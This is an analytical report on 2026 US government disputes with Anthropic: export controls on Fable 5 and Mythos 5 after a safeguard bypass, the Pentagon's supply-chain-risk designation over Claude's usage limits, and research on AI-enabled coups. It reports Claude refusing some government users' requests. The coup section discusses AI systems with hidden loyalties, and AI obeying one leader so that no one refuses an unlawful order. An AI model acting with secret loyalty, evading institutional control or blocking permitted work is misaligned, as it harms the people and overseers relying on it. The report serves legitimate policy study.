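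Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown, which had the text, were more doubtful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without a ruling.

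The order would also have burdened American companies that used the models if it had stayed in force. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every internal tool that sent requests to the models, since a foreign employee might be using one of the models without knowing it.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

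Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic itself had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Fable 5 contained a similarly capable model behind safeguards, so if someone could get past them, anyone with an account might be able to use it for hacking. An official who believed this had good reason to act before an attack happened.

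David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who defended the administration, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Nolan also mentions a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. It is unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said that they never raised this suspicion with the company.

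Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow gaps, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

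The main factual question is whether the bypass exposed abilities that only a Mythos-class model had. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If this is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was shut off.

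Anthropic ran those tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was not a neutral judge. But its claims are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check them. The government published no technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not present the evaluation.

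Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It was reasonable to ask Anthropic to fix the gap, since it could do so in about two weeks, but that does not explain why everyone had to lose the model in the meantime. A source close to Anthropic said the company had only 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. Another told Reuters that the government had helped test the model before its release and had approved it.

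Almost everyone in the dispute had interests beyond security. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The administration had argued bitterly with Anthropic over military use for months, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Its request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion that it was only retaliating against Anthropic.

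More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The signatories included leaders at Nvidia, which had agreed to invest in Anthropic. Security firms also had an interest in keeping a useful tool, though they could still have been right about its value.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. He argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd to ban Britain from using a model while favouring sales of advanced chips to China.

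### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies on an approved list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for a few more days, so the government was relying on its choice of users instead of the safeguards.

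Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. The table shows who had access at each stage:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Not yet released | About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Not yet released | Anthropic announced places for about 150 more |
| 9 June | General public | A small number of partners got Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody had Mythos 5, but some early partners kept Mythos Preview |
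| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US institutions could get Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | General public | A set of US organisations had Mythos 5, and most foreign partners were waiting |

"General public" excludes users in China, where Anthropic does not allow access.

The controls lasted 18 days, but they changed Anthropic's relationship with the government. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick had also reserved the right, in his letter of 26 June, to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

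President Trump had signed an order on 2 June for a voluntary scheme that let developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers may find it hard to treat the scheme as voluntary after that answer.

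Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off access worldwide with fewer checks than it needs to approve a single shipment. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

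### Foreign governments and companies

Foreign users had been asking for access since April. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that Indian payment companies wanted to test their own systems with the model. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not yet been able to test the model. The Next Web reports that Germany's central bank then called on the European Union to demand access, arguing that banks could not otherwise prepare for an attacker with such a model.

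Getting access could be slow, as it was for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to argue for giving it access, and by about 1 June it had an offer, though The Next Web reports that the two sides were still negotiating the conditions. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, when much of the head start that the programme was supposed to give defenders had passed. Techzine reports that a version 5.1 existed by then, but ENISA did not get it.

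The US government also worried about some of the foreign organisations to which Anthropic had given access. According to Semafor, officials thought certain partners were too closely linked to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. When they restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, they included only American institutions on their list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose ability to defend themselves had suffered because they lost access.

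Fable 5 was available for only three days before the order, but the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral had already started work on a European alternative. Mistral stands to gain customers from distrust of American suppliers, but the June order gave governments a reason for that distrust apart from Mistral's marketing.

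Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The evidence supports this, since the order named no ally as a target and American users lost access too. But a British hospital can still lose a system because the US government is worried about China. The hospital is dependent because the US government can cut off its access, whatever the intent in this case.

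Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) proposes that middle powers work together, building on a loose network for sharing information about AI risks that includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan. Together they might negotiate better terms of access than ENISA got alone, but an American company would still own the model and the US government could still restrict it.

### The argument over staged access

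The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's case for using the gap between closed and open-weight models to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Suppose a software company can fix 20 severe flaws a week, and a new model can find 200 in its code on the first day. If attackers get the model at the same time, they have up to ten weeks to use flaws that the company knows about but has not yet fixed. If the company gets the model ten weeks before they do, it can fix all 200 first.

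The benefits can also reach people without access. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries that Anthropic left out. This is a good reason to start with companies that make widely used software, even though many of these companies are already rich and powerful.

Few people outside a bank can inspect the code of its internal payment system, and a repair to Firefox will not fix that code. Organisations with systems like this have to wait if they are left off the list. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, and the 200 or so in Project Glasswing were at most one in a thousand of them.

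Critics of staged access have good reason to question who chooses the recipients. Anthropic's early partners included three of its financial backers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They were sensible choices because so much of the world runs on their software, but a company with a commercial stake in the recipients should not be the only one deciding who gets access. Government officials also have conflicts of interest. The National Security Agency defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may benefit from some flaws that defenders would like to fix. There is no public evidence that this affected anyone's access.

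Under a general release, no one would choose who could use the model, but attackers would get it on the first day, when defenders had fixed almost nothing. Fable 5 was a compromise that gave the public the model's other abilities while classifiers blocked most of its hacking skills. These restrictions also hindered honest security workers, whose requests can look just like an attacker's. Anthropic's scheme for verified security professionals relaxes some of these restrictions, but Anthropic has to decide who counts as a professional.

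Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to decide when models are available. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the order, including protection against political favouritism. Published criteria and a right of appeal would have helped both the companies waiting for Mythos Preview in April and Anthropic in June.

An expiry date on the restrictions might help even more. Restricting a model protects people only while attackers lack a comparable one, which in this case was probably a matter of months, but the habit of asking Washington for permission could last much longer.

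## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026, more than three months before it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The government and Anthropic had disagreed over which of them decides how the armed forces may use Claude.

### What the military did with Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin recounts what followed. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The terms let the department use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million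 to spread its technology through the department.

Little is publicly known about particular missions. In April 2026, three appeals judges wrote that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The military has also confirmed using AI tools in the conflict with Iran, with people making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

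Anthropic restricts the public version of Claude by training it to behave well, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. It has much less control over Claude Gov. Claude Gov's safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the military's requests, or change or shut down a model it has delivered. The usage policy for military customers is just a contractual promise, and Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

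### Two limits and a demand for none

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autonomous warfare, Claude might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold location data on millions of people but have too few analysts to track each of them. An AI model could do that tracking without any change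 in the law.

Amodei presented the limits as advice from people who knew how the models behaved, but Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The difference matters because better models would resolve the objection about reliability but make the objection about surveillance more pressing.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth objected to any such limit. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

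Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had two more specific complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. The call would have been required only for the two prohibited uses, though a commander has good reason not to want to phone a supplier in the middle of a war. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei told the department before the break that Anthropic had no objection to how the department had used Claude in that operation.

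### The break

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

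Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received a letter about the determination the same day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March and did not see the determination itself until after that.

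Losing the contract would hardly have hurt Anthropic. Spread over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors was far more threatening, because so many large companies sell something to the armed forces. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it to express concern.

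### One label under two laws

A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials keep a supplier out of government systems if someone might use its products to spy on them or sabotage them. Congress first gave the Pentagon this power in 2010, out of concern about attacks through a globalised technology industry. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". It had never used the power against an American company before.

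Hegseth designated Anthropic under that law and also under a similar one from 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts:

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What officials can protect | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| What the supplier is owed | No hearing in advance, but officials must notify Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which officials can delay in an emergency |
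| Who hears a challenge | A federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, officials must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The designation stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains. A company that builds planning software for the army cannot put Claude in it, but can still use Claude in products for hospitals. Hegseth's announcement went much further and, read literally, would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' questions. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to order that.

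### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. Lin accepted that the speech was protected because Amodei had been arguing in public about how far a government should use advanced AI. She relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became hostile "through the press".

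The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin did not believe that it would have. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and raised no concern about its reliability. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, so accepting the contract would not have removed the supposed risk.

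Michael's main technical fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. By the time of the ruling, the government had no evidence for this, and nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not access or alter a model after delivery. The government's lawyers instead argued that a future model might have hidden flaws. They conceded that this was no more likely with Anthropic than with any other developer, and the department tests each new model before using it.

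Lin also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it, and that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was based on the designation under the 2018 law, which was still in force.

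### The appeals court ruling

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend that designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital technology during a war.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

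Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, her disagreement stemmed from the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The definition lists sabotage, malicious additions and data theft, then adds a catch-all for anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Read narrowly, that phrase covers only similar hostile tampering, which would exclude Anthropic, but a broad reading could include a developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

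The broad reading would give officials enormous discretion, since every major developer trains its models to refuse something. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, CCIA (2026) warns that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but some of its members compete with Anthropic.

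The two courts disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which are hard to explain as protection for military systems. The appeals court was considering only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was an obvious reason for that exclusion, regardless of what anyone had said to the press.

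It is a much weaker reason to call the supplier a potential saboteur. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government has a partial answer, because Claude could still have reached the Pentagon inside contractors' products. But the government presumably didn't need to declare a threat to national security to tell those contractors not to use Claude.

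The majority's evidence on reliability is also weaker than it appears. One of the refusals that government lawyers cited most often occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. Still, a military buyer could reasonably worry that a model might refuse an order, even without proof of malice.

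On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request include former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

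The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch, though three is a small number on which to base a forecast.

### Whether the refusal limited the military

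Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The department had other candidates too, since it had also made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Hegseth's order of 9 January requires the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so a replacement has to accept the term Anthropic rejected unless officials make an exception.

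OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about the terms. Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI, so he was not impartial. But his criticism is still a good reason to ask whether the supplier in any such deal can stop a use it objects to or only advise against it.

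If the aim was to keep the US military from using AI in these two ways, Anthropic's refusal probably achieved little beyond delay. The military had given itself six months to replace Anthropic's product with another. Civilian suppliers switched too, including one Anthropic partner that moved to a competing model to keep its contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government was less willing to do without Anthropic once the company had a model nobody else could match. In April, less than two months after Trump said "we don't need it", White House officials were discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model. Lin's temporary order had lifted the general ban by then. The episode suggests that a supplier's refusal gives it leverage only while its product is clearly better than the alternatives, and Mythos Preview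 was only about four months ahead of OpenAI's model in hacking.

A joint refusal by all the leading American developers would be harder to get around than Anthropic's alone. But the Pentagon could still run an open-weight model on its own computers, and the best of these are only months behind the companies' best models. A joint refusal would also give a handful of executives the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting.

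Employees might have more influence than their companies' contracts suggest. Some OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, even though their employers were competing for the same work. A developer can replace a lost customer more easily than it can replace a team of leading researchers. But that influence will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

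### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but neither can remove Amodei. Anthropic's limits might be wise, but another supplier could use the same freedom to refuse to help defend an ally because the supplier has factories in the attacking country. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His brief was the only outside one supporting the government in the appeal.

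Anthropic can reply that it never tried to set defence policy. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, offered to help the department move to another supplier and had no means of interfering with the models it had delivered. On this view, the government remained free to build autonomous weapons without Claude.

This reply holds only while the Pentagon has other suppliers. If it can easily replace Claude, Anthropic has no veto, but its refusal also protects nobody from surveillance. The refusal does constrain the government if nobody else can supply an equally good model, but it then gives Anthropic a veto over elected leaders. People who want Anthropic to restrain the state therefore have to accept some of the veto power Hegseth complained about.

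The argument for accepting it is that AI could replace the officials who have always been able to refuse a ruler's orders. The developer may then be one of the few outsiders still able to refuse them.

It would be a poor substitute for those officials. They could judge the particular orders they saw, whereas Anthropic's executives had to decide in advance and could not see how the military used Claude. Thousands of people with different consciences are also harder to pressure than one company with shareholders and other government business. The threat to Anthropic's revenue was large enough to make the next supplier think carefully before refusing.

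A developer could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, which would put the check closer to the decision. But a model can misjudge what is lawful, and the appeals court counted Claude's built-in restrictions among the reasons for excluding it. If officials apply that reasoning widely, they will favour models that never refuse an order, even one a soldier should refuse.

### What legislation could do

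The "any lawful use" standard restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does. A directive the Pentagon adopted in 2012 calls for human judgement over the use of force, but a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Anthropic's limits were no more durable, because the company could drop them in a later negotiation. They also applied only to its own models.

Congress could require an identified officer to approve an attack before an AI system carries it out, and a warrant before an agency uses AI to search bulk data about Americans. Such a law would bind every agency and cover every model, including open-weight models on military servers. It would still apply after a change of president or supplier. Elected representatives would have written it, which answers the objection to unelected executives setting limits on military use. Commanders would also know the rules before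 an operation began.

Congress could also clarify what counts as a supply-chain risk. It might require evidence that a supplier intends to tamper with its product, and give the Pentagon a separate power to exclude products whose terms it cannot accept. The military could then avoid a supplier it considers unreliable without labeling it a security threat, and a supplier could turn down a contract without risking its business with other customers.

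The details of such a law would be difficult to settle. A missile defence system may have only seconds to react, too little time for someone to approve each shot, so the law would have to treat it differently from a drone that searches for people to attack. "Mass surveillance" would need a definition that agencies could not avoid by dividing one large search into many small ones. Much of this work is secret, and a ban is of little use if only the people it restrains can tell whether they have broken it. Inspectors outside the chain of command would need records of what the systems did and the technical skill to check them.

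Congress might choose weaker limits than Anthropic wanted, or none. Anthropic would then have a harder time claiming that it was merely filling a gap in the law, but it could still decline to sell.

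## Whether a small group could seize a government with AI

A law that limits military AI restrains a president only if somebody would refuse an order to break it. At present, soldiers and officials can refuse. Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could take over the work of soldiers and officials and let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

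Nobody has ever seized a government this way. The argument is a forecast based on how AI might work and on how people have taken power without it. It also concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It has five steps:

1. Nobody can take or hold power alone, because soldiers, officials and workers have to cooperate.
2. AI systems could do enough of these people's work to make their cooperation unnecessary.
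3. Those systems might obey one leader, openly or secretly, or a few people might have far better AI than everyone else.
4. Somebody in that position would use it to take power.
5. Courts, rivals, armed forces and the public would fail to stop them or to reverse the result.

### The cooperation check

Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs help from 500 people, such as army officers, police commanders and election officials. Any of them can stop the plan by refusing, and each refuses with probability 1%, whatever the others do. The chance that all 500 comply is:

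0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%

The plan would almost certainly fail, even though each person is almost certain to obey. If AI systems that always obeyed replaced half of these people, the chance of full compliance would still be about 8%. It would rise to 61% if 50 people remained and 90% if 10 did. In this example, the possibility that someone refuses remains a substantial check until AI has replaced nearly everyone.

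The numbers are invented, and the assumption that people decide independently is unrealistic. For *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants, and concluded that coups are coordination games. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game each person has a reason to do what others are doing. An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot, and one who resists a winning coup may start a civil war. Many officers therefore support whoever they expect to win, even if they prefer the other side.

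This is why plotters have often captured radio stations. They announce that the army supports them, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to come true. A small part of an army can win this way against a majority that dislikes it, because the people in that majority don't know how many others agree with them.

Expectations like these can change the result of the example completely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the president convinces all 500 people that the plan has already succeeded, and each then refuses with a probability of only 0.01%. Otherwise, each refuses with a probability of about 1.4%, which keeps the average at 1%. The chance that everyone complies is now:

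0.3 × 0.9999^500 + 0.7 × 0.986^500 ≈ 0.29, or 29%

The plan is about 40 times as likely to succeed, even though the average person is no more obedient than before. Expectations can also hurt plotters, since a few visible refusals may convince everyone else that the coup is failing.

Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's book also titled *Seizing Power*, finds the case studies convincing but points out that Singh's theory assumes officers care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their politics. The theory's only statistical support is that senior officers succeed more often and that past successes predict later ones. Senior officers might succeed more often simply because they command more troops.

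Decisions by copies of an AI model would be even more correlated than decisions by officers. If 500 copies of one model received the same order and always made the same choice, a 1% chance of refusal would mean a 99% chance that all of them complied. Replacing 500 people with one model therefore removes the protection of having many people who might each refuse, even if the model is as likely to refuse as the average person it replaced.

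### How AI could remove the check

In the simplest scenario, AI systems openly obey a leader. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson says that US law as written might allow a robot army to follow the president's instructions without checks, since the president is commander-in-chief. He thinks this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, whose framers did not plan for robots.

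A system could also have a hidden loyalty, secretly favouring one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. The institution could depend on it for years without finding out. The danger would be greatest if many ministries and military units used the same model, because one hidden loyalty would affect them all. Researchers have shown that simple hidden behaviour is possible. But Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the models of the time were not clever enough to keep up a sophisticated hidden agenda, and that enough testing would probably expose one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is less reassuring now.

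The remaining possibility is that a small group has exclusive access to the most capable AI. If a company could run 100 million copies of a model as capable as a top expert, its chief executive could use 1% of that computing power to run a million expert assistants. They could look for legal loopholes, plan a political campaign or search for flaws in military software. People outside the company might have only an older model with more restrictions, and most employees might not know what the best one could do.

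People would also have to want to use such an advantage. Davidson expects many chief executives to use AI to increase their influence a little. As an early example, he accuses Elon Musk of altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk likes. He is much less sure that an executive would build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. The Grok example doesn't show that someone willing to influence a chatbot's opinions would also try to overthrow a government.

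### Three routes to power

Davidson divides the ways of seizing a country into three routes. Each needs a technical capability and a failure by the institutions that ought to prevent it:

| Route | Capability needed | Institutional failure needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Autonomous weapons that can do soldiers' work, or the ability to hack many of them at once | The armed forces let one person command too many of these weapons, or fail to secure them | Armed forces use AI, but no country is publicly known to have a robot force that could seize a capital |
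| Privately built force | AI that can design weapons, with robots and factories that can make them | The government fails to notice the build-up or stop it in time | No AI company is publicly known to have such a force |
| Gradual removal of checks by an elected leader | AI that can do officials' work, monitor opponents and plan political strategy | Courts, legislators, election officials and the press fail to stop the leader | AI can do some of this work, and leaders have removed checks without it |

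There were more than 200 successful military coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Forethought attributes their rarity there to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons would weaken this protection if they could fight without such soldiers. The weapons might not need to replace the whole army, since some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

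Military AI designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, when it is unclear who is lawfully in charge, would help whoever moved first. Davidson suggests that a coup might succeed if 10% of military systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing. Designers therefore can't assume that inaction is the prudent choice.

Weapons manufacturers already own large numbers of weapons, but Davidson knows of no case in which one used them to stage a coup. He offers two explanations: weapons need soldiers to operate them, and armies buy from several companies, which would have to conspire. AI could remove the first obstacle if the weapons operated themselves, and the second if one developer's models designed and ran most of them. A private force would also need a large industrial base. Forethought imagines a company that automates its own workforce, comes to dominate much of industry,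 and then converts its factories to make weapons. A government would have many chances to intervene before the factories were converted.

The gradual route has the clearest precedent. Venezuela had been a democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez won power, and by 2020 observers widely considered it authoritarian. A leader on this route can act in public, claim a mandate from voters and defend each step as legal. Davidson therefore thinks heads of state would face lower technical hurdles than company executives, who would need to keep their plans secret.

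AI could help such a leader make fuller use of existing legal powers, which governments often use only occasionally because they have too few staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for tax offences and ignore the same offences by allies. In 2025 Davidson thought that AI was improving faster at persuasion than at political strategy, because a developer can train a model on many conversations, whereas a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

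### Rival developers

If several developers have equally good models, a plotter's opponents can use AI too. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise and AI begins to improve AI, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. The number had not shrunk by late 2026, and the leading models were still only months ahead of their rivals. A lead of months may be too short for someone to take over a country, though it could be decisive if AI begins to make years' worth of progress in that time.

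Competition among AI companies is much weaker protection against a rogue head of state, whose power comes from command of government systems, than against a rogue company. A senator might have an AI model as good as the president's but could not install it in the army's drones. An opposition party could use its own model to identify an illegal order but would have no authority to cancel it.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as hacking abilities like Mythos's spread, smaller groups could attack important digital infrastructure, perhaps during a political crisis. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A group that shut down the capital's electricity would still have to persuade the army and the civil service to obey it.

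### Physical force and slow armies

Davidson himself doubts that one model would control a robot army. He expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and a developer might be unable to control them all even if its general-purpose model helped design them. Contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign sabotage. He thinks these obstacles might make a coup by a company impossible.

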